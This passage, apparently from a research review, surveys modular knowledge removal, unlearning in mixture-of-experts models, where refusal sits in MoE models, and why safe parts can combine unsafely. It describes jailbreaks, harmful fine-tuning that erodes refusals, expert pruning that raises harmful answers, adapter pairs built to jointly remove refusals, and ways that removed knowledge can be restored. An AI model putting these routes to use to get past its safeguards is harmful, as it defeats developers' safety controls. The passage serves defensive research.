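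Roland and colleagues deleted the labels from half of the training text for models with 400 million parameters. The filtering model was trained on the unlabelled text as if it were all general, so it learned from the sensitive documents in it. GRAM trained the whole network on this text, with every module on. After all the modules were removed, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, the ratios were 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. Absorption would explain this result, but the team has not tested this directly.

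GRAM needed modules about an eighth of their usual size and a slightly smaller core to do this well. The labels were also missing at random, whereas a real classifier would probably miss particular kinds of document, such as a chemistry paper with one dangerous passage. A module that never trained on labelled examples of that kind might not absorb those documents. The researchers list such errors as an open question.

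### LoRA adapters as an alternative

A developer can also train a model on general text only, freeze it, and add a LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. In the 800-million-parameter test, this worked about as well as GRAM when one adapter was on at a time, and it performed similarly to filtering at sizes up to 5 billion parameters. It offers a strong guarantee because text labeled as sensitive never changes the shared weights. But when half the labels were missing, the general model learned from the unlabeled sensitive documents, as the filtered model did, and also scored 0.85 on the removed subjects.

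With all four adapters on, performance dropped in every category, whereas GRAM was as good at virology with four modules on as with one, although it had never trained with all four on together. A hospital laboratory that needs both virology and cybersecurity would therefore do better with GRAM. In a smaller test, Roland and colleagues built GRAM out of LoRA adapters and the branched models out of small feed-forward modules. The results depended on the training method and hardly at all on the shape of the added part, so learning the subjects during pretraining probably matters more than the design of the module. They don't yet know why learning the subjects during pretraining helps the modules combine. Their test also used little sensitive data, which suits adapters, and LoRA might do worse with more.

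### What a removed module leaves behind

Some capabilities may overlap too much with general knowledge to be separated from it. Cloud and colleagues point out that ordinary biology includes much of what someone would need to know to build a biological weapon. Deleting the virology module does not remove this knowledge, and no choice of labels could remove it without making the model useless to biology students. Filtering the training data has the same limit.

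The GRAM models have also had no post-training, so they predict text but haven't learned to follow instructions, reason at length or refuse requests. BAR's reinforcement learning failed when the shared layers stayed frozen, so a developer would probably have to change GRAM's core in post-training too. Examples that touch on virology could then teach the core what pretraining had kept out of it.

All of GRAM's results are measurements of loss. A model's loss on virology papers gives some indication of how much virology it knows, but not of whether it could guide someone through a laboratory procedure. In a few example sentences, removing a module mainly raised the loss on specialist words such as "latency" and "viral", as one would hope. Nobody has checked whether the model gets worse at practical tasks to the same degree.

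The largest GRAM model has only 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not used the method in any production Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will. A company that adopted it would have to test sixteen profiles for safety instead of one model.

Finally, Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to fail if a user puts the missing information into the prompt. A model that can search the web might find that information itself. Removing knowledge can make misuse harder for people who don't have the information, but it does less to stop people who know where to find it.

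### Removing knowledge from a finished MoE model

GRAM requires training from scratch, so it cannot be applied to existing models. In ordinary MoE models, the experts rarely separate by subject well enough for a developer to simply delete the dangerous ones.

Unlearning can go wrong in a new way in these models, by changing the wrong experts. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied four unlearning methods to two small MoE models. In one model, about 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in a layer originally handled most of the tokens in hazardous text. During unlearning, the routers sent these tokens to other experts. The loss on the hazardous text rose as intended, but unlearning damaged unrelated experts and left the ones that held the knowledge unchanged, because they were no longer in use. Freezing the routers did not prevent this, because the vectors reaching them still changed.

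SEUF changes only the expert most involved with the unwanted text and that expert's row of the router. An added penalty keeps the router sending that text to that expert. In Qwen1.5-MoE, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 42% to about 30% both with SEUF and with gradient ascent alone. The general knowledge score fell from 59.8% to 50.1% with SEUF and to 33.9% with gradient ascent alone.

It seems unlikely that changing one expert in one layer could erase facts spread across a whole model. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, argue that the knowledge survives in the other experts that originally handled the text, and that someone who holds the weights can bring those experts back into use. Their method lets unlearning change every expert but restricts the router. If $w_j$ is the router's row for expert $j$ and $x$ is the vector of a token from text the model should keep, an update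 $\Delta w_j$ has to satisfy

$$\Delta w_j \cdot x = 0 \ \text{ if } x \text{ used expert } j, \qquad \Delta w_j \cdot x \le \tau \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\tau$ is how much the expert's score could rise before the router selected it. Ordinary text then keeps its experts, and unlearning has to work on the experts' own weights. Checking every text at every step would take too long, so GRIP enforces the rule approximately. The overlap between the experts chosen before and after unlearning rose from 0.21 to at least 0.94, on a scale where 1 means no change. When the researchers forced text back to its original experts, they recovered 3% of the hazardous knowledge, compared with 11% without GRIP.

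The experts that hold unwanted knowledge may also receive little of the ordinary text that unlearning uses to protect a model's other abilities. In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore give more weight to the ordinary tokens that do reach those experts. General performance was 9% higher than with the best earlier method, for a similar amount of forgetting.

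All three methods leave the altered experts in the model. Jin and colleagues instead move the knowledge into new experts that a developer can take out. Their method, REX, applies a rule like GRAM's to a model that has already learned the dangerous material:

1. In each layer, they find the experts that hazardous text uses more often than general text does. They copy these as new, removable experts and weaken the originals.
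2. They continue training on both kinds of text, with attention and the shared experts frozen. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the original ones. Further penalties teach the router to keep the two apart.
3. They take out the new experts and use a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.
4. They put the new experts back for post-training and remove them again before releasing the model to the public.

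Removing the new experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology questions by 48.4 points and changed the general knowledge score by less than 3 points. The method also worked on two other open-weight models. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised the RMU model's score from 44.1% to 78.3%, but the same fine-tuning raised the REX model's score only from 32.4% to 42.8% (guessing gives 25%).

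REX fills several of the gaps in the evidence for GRAM. It works on a much larger model, it still works after a form of post-training, and it was tested with questions instead of by measuring loss. But the model was fine-tuned with the removable experts attached, so they could absorb hazardous knowledge before the researchers removed them. This procedure suits a developer preparing a model for release, but it provides weaker evidence about what happens when a stranger downloads the public version and trains it on hazardous text. Some of the removal also comes from RMU, which fine-tuning is known to undo.

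### Removing one document at a time

A publisher or a private person may want a model to forget a single document. A separate module for each document would make the model enormous. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) avoid this by letting documents share neurons in different combinations. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 feed-forward neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. An article's title seeds a random number generator, which picks 100 sinks for that article. Two articles share only 1.25 sinks on average (100 × 100 / 8,000).

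This method relies on interference between articles to limit what the shared neurons learn, whereas GRAM has a rule that blocks learning there. Training on all the other articles keeps changing the shared neurons but changes an article's own sinks much less often, so a fact that appears in one article is stored in its sinks first. The error on that fact then shrinks, so training does little to store it in the shared neurons too. Facts that appear in many articles, however, build up in the shared neurons.

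To forget an article, the operator stops using its combination of sinks. In tests, the model then lost most facts found only in that article and kept those that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without it. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. In a separate model trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, fine-tuning reversed ordinary unlearning within 10 steps. When the books' sinks were switched off instead, the model relearned the books during fine-tuning no faster than a model that had never trained on them.

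Developers have to decide before training which units they will be able to remove. If they give each article its own sinks, they can't make the model forget a person named in thousands of articles by switching off a single set. Ghosal and colleagues haven't tested models above one billion parameters or worked out how to post-train a model without blurring the separation.

Permanently deleting an article is harder than switching it off. Each sink serves about 75,000 articles, so setting one article's 100 sinks to zero also removes a small part of many others. One deletion would hardly matter, but 55 would zero about half the pool of sinks. An operator who hosts the model can avoid this by leaving the weights alone and never using the forgotten article's combination of sinks. But once the weights are public, anyone who knows the article's title can regenerate the combination and switch the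 article back on.

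## Where does refusal of harmful requests sit in a sparse model?

Ways of removing dangerous knowledge are still experimental, so developers rely mostly on training their models to refuse harmful requests. The evidence so far suggests that refusal in an MoE model depends on the router, the experts and the layers that every token passes through, to degrees that differ between models. Holding the routing steady during later training protects refusal well, but nobody has shown that a small, fixed group of experts is responsible for refusal.

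### Two accounts of refusal

On the routing account, a model refuses because its router sends harmful requests to a few safety-critical experts that have learned to refuse. On the expert-weight account, the router sends a request to the experts that handle its topic, and those experts produce either an answer or a refusal. A question about making a poison would then go to mostly the same experts as a question about treating poisoning.

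| Change | Result on the routing account | Result on the expert-weight account |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests go to different experts, and all expert weights stay the same | Refusal fails | Refusal survives if the new experts also learned to refuse |
| Routing stays the same, and the weights of the topic's experts change | Refusal survives, unless safety-critical experts are among them | Refusal can fail |
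| A harmless request on the same topic replaces a harmful one | Routing changes clearly | Routing changes little |

Researchers use "safety-critical expert" in two nearly opposite senses. The work on routing drift, described next, uses it for an expert that harmful requests regularly activate and that the model needs in order to refuse them. The later work on routing-aware alignment uses it for an expert that needs repair because it runs more often when a harmful request gets past the model's refusals.

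### Safety routing drift

Companies often let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how such fine-tuning changes the routing of harmful requests. Their measure, safety routing drift, is the KL divergence between the original router's probabilities and the fine-tuned model's at the last token of the request. If the probabilities of a layer's three experts change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the drift is about 0.18.

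The researchers fine-tuned each of three models in two ways, once on 5,500 ordinary instructions and once on 5,000 dialogue summaries with 500 harmful examples mixed in. Drift and the share of harmful requests that the models answered grew in both cases, though the harmful examples did much more damage. Drift and harmfulness were strongly correlated, but both tend to grow as training goes on, so the correlation alone can't show that one causes the other.

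Kim and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift. Their method, SafeMoE, adds a penalty averaged over a set of harmful requests and all the layers:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \text{mean}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{softmax}(s/\tau)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(s'/\tau)\big)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the original and current router scores. A temperature $\tau$ below 1 concentrates the penalty on the top-ranked experts. With $\tau = 0.5$, for example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. By default, training pauses once per pass through the data to apply the penalty on 100 harmful requests, which adds about 2% to training time.

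The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response. The first three models trained on dialogue summarisation data that included the 500 harmful examples, and their usefulness score measures summary quality. The other five trained only on 500 harmful examples, and their usefulness score comes from a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Total parameters | Unsafe before fine-tuning | Unsafe after fine-tuning | Unsafe with the penalty | Usefulness without and with the penalty |
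|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 6.9 billion | 0 | 62 | 5 | 49.3, 48.9 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 billion | 3 | 49 | 0 | 50.4, 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 billion | 0 | 70 | 1 | 52.0, 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 2 | 84 | 7 | 77.5, 79.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 1 | 67 | 4 | 89.1, 88.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 41.9 billion | 2 | 83 | 2 | 80.7, 81.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 7 | 79 | 3 | 89.5, 89.8 |
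| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 7 | 78 | 8 | 66.5, 78.4 |

The weakest result came from OLMoE on a second task, writing database queries, where the penalty cut unsafe responses from 64% to 17%. Usefulness fell by at most about one point, partly because the researchers chose the strongest penalty that kept the loss of task accuracy to about 1%. They did not measure whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

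These results seem to support the routing account strongly, but they also fit another explanation. In the main experiments, fine-tuning changed only the attention layers, through LoRA adapters. The routers and experts kept their original weights, so routing drifted because attention was passing them different vectors. The penalty could restore the routing only by changing those vectors again, which would also change the experts' inputs. Refusal may have returned because the right experts were running, or because the experts' inputs again encoded the request as harmful.

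The researchers also fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights, so the experts themselves learned from the harmful examples. The penalty still cut unsafe responses from 58% to 2%, which they take to confirm that routing is central to safety. This result is better evidence than the LoRA runs, but the penalty could again change weights throughout the model. Applying it only to the upper half of the layers worked about as well as applying it to all of them, but its gradients would still have reached the lower layers.

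### Training that steers around unsafe experts

If routing affects refusal, safety training might succeed by changing the routing alone. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this an alignment shortcut in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They studied jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. A model trained to refuse jailbreaks can lower its error by sending them to experts that already refuse. The experts that used to answer the jailbreaks don't change, so a new jailbreak may reach them again.

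Their remedy, RASA, separates the repair of the experts from the training of the router:

1. The developers pair each harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers.
2. For each expert, they compute how much more often it runs on the jailbreak versions: $\Delta = P(\text{runs} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(\text{runs} \mid \text{plain request})$. They select the 10 to 15% of experts with the largest differences.
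3. They freeze the router and all the other experts, and train the selected ones to refuse the jailbreaks.
4. They freeze all the experts and train the router until its average probabilities on the jailbreaks are close to those on the plain requests.
5. They repeat the process for three rounds, selecting the experts afresh as the model changes.

After training on three kinds of jailbreak, OLMoE gave safe responses to 98 to 100% of held-out requests in the same styles, up from between 10 and 47%. Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from between 4 and 9% to 100%, and Mixtral 8x7B reached at least 97%. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation were harder to stop. On a fixed set of these, the two smaller models gave safe responses 68% and 76% of the time. Against attacks that adapted to the model's answers, a modified version of RASA reached only 45 to 55% on OLMoE.

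RASA also made the models refuse more requests that sound sensitive but are harmless. The share refused rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3. Scores on general tests mostly stayed within four points. Ordinary safety training of all the weights was much worse in both respects. It made Qwen3 refuse 50% to 97% of the harmless requests, and it left OLMoE's scores in school mathematics 27 to 63 points lower than RASA did.

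To look for the shortcut, the researchers recorded which experts the original OLMoE used while reading each jailbreak, then forced the trained models to use the same ones. The fully trained model's rate of safe responses fell from 99–100% to 54–61%, while the RASA model's rate fell only from 100% to 94–96%. The fully trained model's safety evidently depended on its new routing, though not completely, since it still gave safe responses more often than the original model.

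The comparison disadvantages the fully trained model. Its routing had moved five to nine times as far from the original as RASA's had, so restoring the old routing disturbed it much more. Its experts had also adapted to new inputs, and forcing the old choices on them might have damaged any behaviour, including refusal. Forcing equally large but random routing changes on both models would show how much of the drop comes from disruption alone. Full training also moved jailbreaks only slightly away from the experts that Liang and colleagues consider unsafe, which still ran 82 to 85% as often on jailbreaks as before.

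Other tests in the paper support the expert-weight account. Moving only the repaired experts into the original OLMoE, with its router unchanged, raised its rate of safe responses from 10% to 74%. Training the router without repairing any experts lowered the rate from 47% to 18% on one kind of jailbreak and from 10% to 8% on another, so routing jailbreaks more like plain harmful requests was not enough to make the model refuse them. Training the experts without the router step gave safe-response rates of 88 to 100% on the kind of jailbreak used in training, although it sometimes made the model refuse more harmless requests.

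It is less clear whether the selected experts were special before RASA trained them. Restoring their original weights in the repaired model cut safe responses from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts left 92%. But RASA had trained only the selected experts, so most of the random ones had no training to undo. In another test, the researchers trained randomly chosen experts to refuse, and the models again resisted the jailbreaks, but refusals of harmless requests rose by a further 22 to 72 points. Liang and colleagues attribute this result to the same shortcut. A simpler reading is that many experts can learn to refuse, and that choosing them carefully mainly limits the side effects.

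The selected experts may partly reflect how a jailbreak is worded. In OLMoE, 86 to 96% of the selected experts were in the first four of 16 layers, where routing tends to depend heavily on the words themselves. When the researchers averaged the differences over many batches of text, the selected experts were spread almost evenly across the layers. Kim and colleagues found the largest routing drift in the upper layers of the same model family. The two groups measured different things, so their results don't conflict, but they also don't identify a common set of safety experts.

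### Routing and topic

Direct comparisons of routing also support the expert-weight account, in which refusal depends more on the experts' weights than on which experts are chosen. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, found that routing changed far more with the topic of a request than with whether the model refused it. In a follow-up, *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), from the same group, compared harmful requests with harmless ones that had the same topic and structure. Routing diverged by 0.10 for these pairs, compared with 0.23 to 0.24 for requests paired at random.

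A divergence of 0.10 is not zero, and the harmful and harmless versions necessarily differ in some of their words. An average over all experts could also hide a large change in one or two of them. These comparisons make it unlikely that routers sort requests mainly by whether they are harmful, but a few experts could still respond to harm within each topic.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that some experts in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE came first in the router's ranking much more often on harmful requests. In Mixtral and OLMoE, however, these experts were no better than randomly chosen ones at indicating where the model's refusal signal was strong. They were better in gpt-oss-20b, but the signal's apparent concentration there was partly an effect of counting only the top-ranked expert, because that model gives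 its four active experts nearly equal weight.

Part of the refusal signal in these models lay outside the experts. This part seemed to grow in gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral when the model received written safety instructions with the request. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention carries refusals prompted by such instructions, while the experts hold refusals learned in training, though they have not tested attention separately. They also suggest that some experts may detect harm and others produce the refusal. Experts that detect harm would stand out in routing counts even if the refusal came from elsewhere in the model.

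### Running fewer experts

Some operators speed up an MoE model by running fewer experts per token than it used in training. This makes it possible to test the effect of changing the routing without changing the weights. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models with about two thirds of their usual experts and gave them harmful requests with an instruction not to refuse. Qwen1.5-MoE's rate of harmful answers rose from 46.6% to 65.0%, OLMoE's by 9.5 points and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's by 6.6 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the rise in harmful answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Moonlight became somewhat safer.

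The obvious explanation under the routing account is that some of the dropped experts were needed for refusal. But in models that don't rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, dropping experts also reduces how much the routed experts contribute to the layer's output. If such a model gives its four selected experts weights of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, dropping the last one lowers their total from 0.60 to 0.55.

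Separate tests distinguished the effect of dropping experts from the effect of lowering their total weight. Lowering the total weight while keeping every expert made all three affected models less safe. Dropping experts while restoring the total weight made only Qwen1.5-MoE less safe. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the strength of the experts' combined output therefore seems to have mattered more than the absence of particular experts. All five models that skip the rescaling step became less safe at some setting. Of the four that rescale, only Qwen3 became less safe, and only with two of its eight experts left, when its accuracy had also collapsed.

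Most of the damage occurred while the model read the request and began its reply. Of the 101 responses that became harmful in Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 already differed from the original at the first token (a word or word piece). Running the full set of experts for the request and the first eight tokens of the reply, then fewer experts for the rest, kept the change in harmful answers between −0.6 and +1.3 points. This may help explain why Kim and colleagues' penalty works even though it covers only the last token of a request, since the model uses that position to choose the first token of its reply.

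### Experts that always run

Every request passes through the shared experts, whichever other experts the router picks. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (*SEAL*, 2026) trained only these shared experts to prefer safe responses, using small LoRA adapters. The share of plain harmful requests answered fell in all four models tested: from 27.5% to 15.6% in Qwen1.5-MoE, 61.3% to 8.5% in DeepSeekMoE, 20.7% to 2.4% in GLM-4.7-Flash and 5.8% to 1.1% in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Average scores on five general tests fell by less than one point.

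The researchers also compared training different parts of Qwen1.5-MoE, using a version of the method that protects neurons already linked to safety. Training the shared expert lowered harmful answers to 13.1%, while training three routed experts with about as many adjustable parameters lowered them only to 22.2%. Training both lowered them to 8.2%. However, the shared expert also had more tokens to learn from. The comparison shows that a shared expert is a good place to add refusal, but the model's original refusals may have been located elsewhere.

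Where refusal sits can vary widely between models. In Qwen3.5, the shared expert is small, and most of the safety behaviour seems to sit in the routed experts. After Meng and colleagues disabled safety-related neurons in those experts, the model answered 13.2% of harmful requests with the extra training and 5.9% without it. After the same kind of damage, DeepSeekMoE was far safer with the extra training, answering 13.8% of harmful requests compared with 74.2% without it.

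### How far the accounts conflict

Both accounts can be partly right. Kim and colleagues compare a model's routing of a request with its earlier routing of the same request, so their results don't require harmful requests to have their own experts. A harmful chemistry question might go to the chemistry experts, which learned to refuse it during safety training. If later fine-tuning sends that question to experts without such training, refusal can fail, even though the router has always chosen experts by topic.

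The main disagreement is over whether a few experts handle refusal across topics. None of the experiments above meets the standards that Salomone and colleagues applied to Command A+ for calling a group of experts a module. The results with random experts, shared experts and attention make it unlikely that a single small group handles refusal in most of the models tested, although gpt-oss-20b may be a partial exception. BAR's safety expert shows that developers can add refusal through one part of a model, but it doesn't show that refusal stays in that part.

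A cleaner experiment would start from a model that refuses and a fine-tuned copy that no longer does. Researchers could record which experts each uses on the same harmful requests, then test all four combinations of original or changed routing with original or changed expert weights, keeping the attention layers fixed. The results would support the routing account if refusal changed with the routing, or the expert-weight account if it changed with the weights. Researchers would also need to test random routing changes of the same size, to measure the effect of disruption alone, and harmless requests on the same topics, to detect a model that refuses everything.

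The models that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned through attention alone allow an even simpler test, because their experts and routers never changed. Researchers could make such a model use the original model's expert choices while keeping its fine-tuned attention layers. If it refused harmful requests again, the changed choice of experts had been the problem. If it still answered them, the cause would be the vectors that attention passes on, which neither account covers. The software that replays expert choices in reinforcement learning can already do most of this.

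Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Liang and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on OLMoE, which is hundreds of times smaller than the largest open models. Small models can also be poor at refusing. In Kim and colleagues' tests, an OLMoE model whose instructions called it "helpful and harmless" gave no unsafe responses before fine-tuning. In Marbut and colleagues' tests, an OLMoE model without such instructions answered 64% of harmful requests drawn from the same collection. The teams also used different judges, but the size of the gap suggests that some of these experiments studied models that refused only weakly from the start. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) studied a much larger model, with 320 billion parameters, and reports that earlier work had not measured how refusal is divided between experts and attention.

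## Is a system built from safe parts itself safe?

Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, and researchers have observed this both in combined adapters and in the software around AI agents. Such failures may still be rare in ordinary use. Merging language models sometimes weakens refusals, depending mainly on the starting model and the added skill. Engineers in other fields do build safe systems from separately checked parts, but they can state exactly what each part needs from the others and how it will behave if those needs are met, which nobody can yet do for a neural module.

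### Two safe parts and a forbidden result

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. A rule $S \to T$ means that a system with every capability in $S$ also gains those in $T$. The closure of a set $A$, written $\text{cl}(A)$, contains the capabilities in $A$ and all those gained by applying the rules until nothing new appears. $A$ is safe when $\text{cl}(A)$ contains nothing from $F$, the set of forbidden capabilities.

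The smallest case has three capabilities and one joint dependency, $\{u_1, u_2\} \to \{f\}$, where $f$ is forbidden. Suppose that $u_1$ is reading patients' records, $u_2$ is sending messages to anyone, and $f$ is leaking the records. One agent has only $u_1$ and another has only $u_2$:

$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

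Each agent passes a safety check alone, but the pair can leak the records. The failure depends on the joint rule, which has more than one precondition. If every rule had a single precondition, the pair could reach only what at least one of the agents could reach alone.

The theorem shows that checking what each part can do separately cannot guarantee the safety of the whole. One example is enough to prove this, so the theorem doesn't show that failure is likely. Spera found joint dependencies in 42.6% of 900 recorded agent tasks, but most are presumably harmless. For instance, an agent that books travel may need both a price and a visa check before it can reserve a flight. Spera also acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Security researchers have studied for decades how people combine permissions to gain forbidden access.

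If the rules are known, it is easy to check a particular combination by computing its closure. A combination is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one member makes it safe. Spera describes checking for this property as coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general solution is known. This looks like a mistake, because computing the closure once for the whole combination and once with each member left out gives the answer quickly. Listing all the minimally unsafe combinations can take much longer. If a forbidden result needs ten steps, and either of two parts can supply each step, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, such combinations. A greater difficulty for neural networks is that nobody knows the rules.

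Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents proven safe alone can be unsafe as a group. They further argue that no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it is safe, even on its own. Their example is an agent that runs one program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will run the dangerous program requires knowing whether the first one finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. With limits on memory and running time, an algorithm can decide the question, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Although these results rule out a test that works for all agents, an engineer can still build a particular agent that is easy to prove safe, such as one that can only use a calculator.

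### From agents to modules in one network

Spera's model fits agents that exchange results fairly well, but it fits modules inside one network less well because they work on the same vectors and produce a single output. A module has no fixed list of capabilities, since what it does depends on the vectors it receives. One module can also cancel what another adds.

Parts that are safe separately can still fail together because their effects add up. Suppose a model refuses a request when an internal score is above zero, and a harmful request has a score of 1.0. Two adapters trained for unrelated skills each happen to lower that score by 0.6. With either adapter loaded, the score is 0.4 and the model refuses, but with both loaded, the score is −0.2 and the model answers. In an MoE layer whose routing weights add up to 1, two experts with these effects would together lower the score by only 0.6,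 because the layer averages their outputs. But effects from different layers can add up.

Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, showed on three open models that two adapters can be built so that each alone leaves refusals intact but the two combined remove most of them. This shows that the theorem's negative conclusion applies to neural modules, but not how often such pairs occur by accident.

Combining modules can also remove abilities, which can't happen in Spera's model. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a one-billion-parameter model, one to rate medical requests on a four-level scale of harm and the other to refuse harmful requests. They then merged the two in four ways. The merged models refused 81 to 85% of harmful requests, close to the refusal model's 88.0%, but accuracy in rating harm fell from 77.0% to at most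 12.9%.

The two sets of weight changes were almost perpendicular, not opposite. The refusal training had changed each layer's weights four to five times as much as the other training, probably in part because it used about 29 times as many examples. When the researchers matched the amount of data, the models merged with three of the four methods still rated at most 10.5% of requests correctly. The model merged with the fourth method reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. Random guessing on a four-level scale would give 25%, and the original model scored 0.3%, so a low score may partly mean that a model no longer answers in the required format. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the merged models can't tell mild harm from severe harm.

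Because capabilities only accumulate in Spera's model, any subset of a safe system is also safe. This doesn't hold for a model that depends on one part to refuse harmful requests. BAR, for example, refused fewer of them before the researchers added its safety expert. A developer who offers optional modules therefore has to test what happens when a customer leaves one out as well as when they add one.

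### What merging does to refusals

Developers usually describe a merge in terms of task vectors. A task vector $\tau_i$ is the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of the base model it started from. The merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, f(\tau_i)$$

where $\lambda_i$ sets the strength of each skill and $f$ stands for any trimming or rescaling that the merging method applies.

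In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that merging one unsafe model with safe ones could produce an unsafe model. To prevent this, they added safety examples and used them to choose how to merge the models. This failure differs from the one in the theorem because one of the models was already unsafe, so checking each model before merging would catch it.

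Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, merged either a mathematics skill or a skill from an "uncensored" model into each of three base models, using four methods at five strengths and producing 120 merged models. They gave each one 400 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful only if two automated judges agreed. Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses to 20% of the requests, Llama 3.1 8B to 17% and Mistral 7B to 48%.

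The mathematics skill did not weaken refusals in Qwen or Llama. The rate of harmful responses fell to as low as 9% and 7%, but the researchers attribute most of the drop to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. In Mistral, both skills raised the rate, to between 51% and 65%. The choice of merging method made little difference. Adding any skill may make a base model less safe if it already refuses poorly, but a harmless skill can apparently be added safely if the model refuses reliably.

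The team also tested 50 of the requests, chosen at random, with an automated attack that adapts to each model. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses with the mathematics skill at a strength of 0.6.

| Model | Plain requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with mathematics | 10 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with mathematics | 6 | 12 |
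| Mistral 7B | 50 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B with mathematics | 64 | 54 |

The merged Qwen and Llama models look about equally safe on plain requests, but the Qwen model is much easier to attack. With only 50 requests, the margins of error are wide (17 to 42% for the merged Qwen model under attack), but two other kinds of attack ranked the models the same way. The merge didn't cause the weakness, since unmerged Qwen did worse under attack. In a more extreme case, merged Gemma-2-9B gave harmful responses to 2% of plain requests and 60% of attacks, down from 64% of attacks before merging. Testing a merged model only with plain requests can therefore miss a weakness inherited from the base model.

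Each of these merges added one skill to one base model. With plain addition and $\lambda = 1$, the formula returns the fine-tuned model. The study therefore provides good evidence about how well a base model's refusals persist after a new skill is added, but little about how several added skills interact.

Merging can also make a model safer. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a fine-tuned model with its original version reduces the loss of safety from fine-tuning. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* reports that adding a task vector for safety to medical and financial models made them much safer with little or no loss of skill.

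Blending in the other direction weakens the effects of safety training. When *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed instruction-tuned models with their untuned bases, scores for avoiding toxic text fell toward the base level, while scores for hazardous knowledge barely moved. The paper argues that such a blend must be at least as safe as the base. Its measurements are consistent with this, but the argument assumes that a blend can't be less safe than both of the models in it. That assumption needs testing for each blend, because averaging the weights of two networks can produce behaviour that neither had.

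*AlignMerge* (2025) reports that models made by simple merging sometimes begin with a refusal and then give partial help anyway. A test that looks only for refusal phrases would count those answers as safe.

### Failures that need three parts

Agent software provides more direct evidence of accidental failures. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding program that holds the agent's memory, instructions, reusable procedures and tools. Some harnesses now update these components automatically as the agent gains experience. Suppose one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another gives that group access to a bank account. Bob can then use the account, although neither update alone would have given him access.

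Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such cases without any attacker. They generated updates with existing self-improvement methods and ran every agent on Qwen3-32B. For each pair of updates, they tested the original harness, each update alone and both together. A pair was eligible only if the original was safe and each update alone was both safe and useful. A triple was eligible only if the original, all three single updates and all three pairs passed. They also examined the agent's actions to confirm that the violation appeared only when the updates were active together.

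| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Eligible triples | Unsafe only with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | too few to test | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

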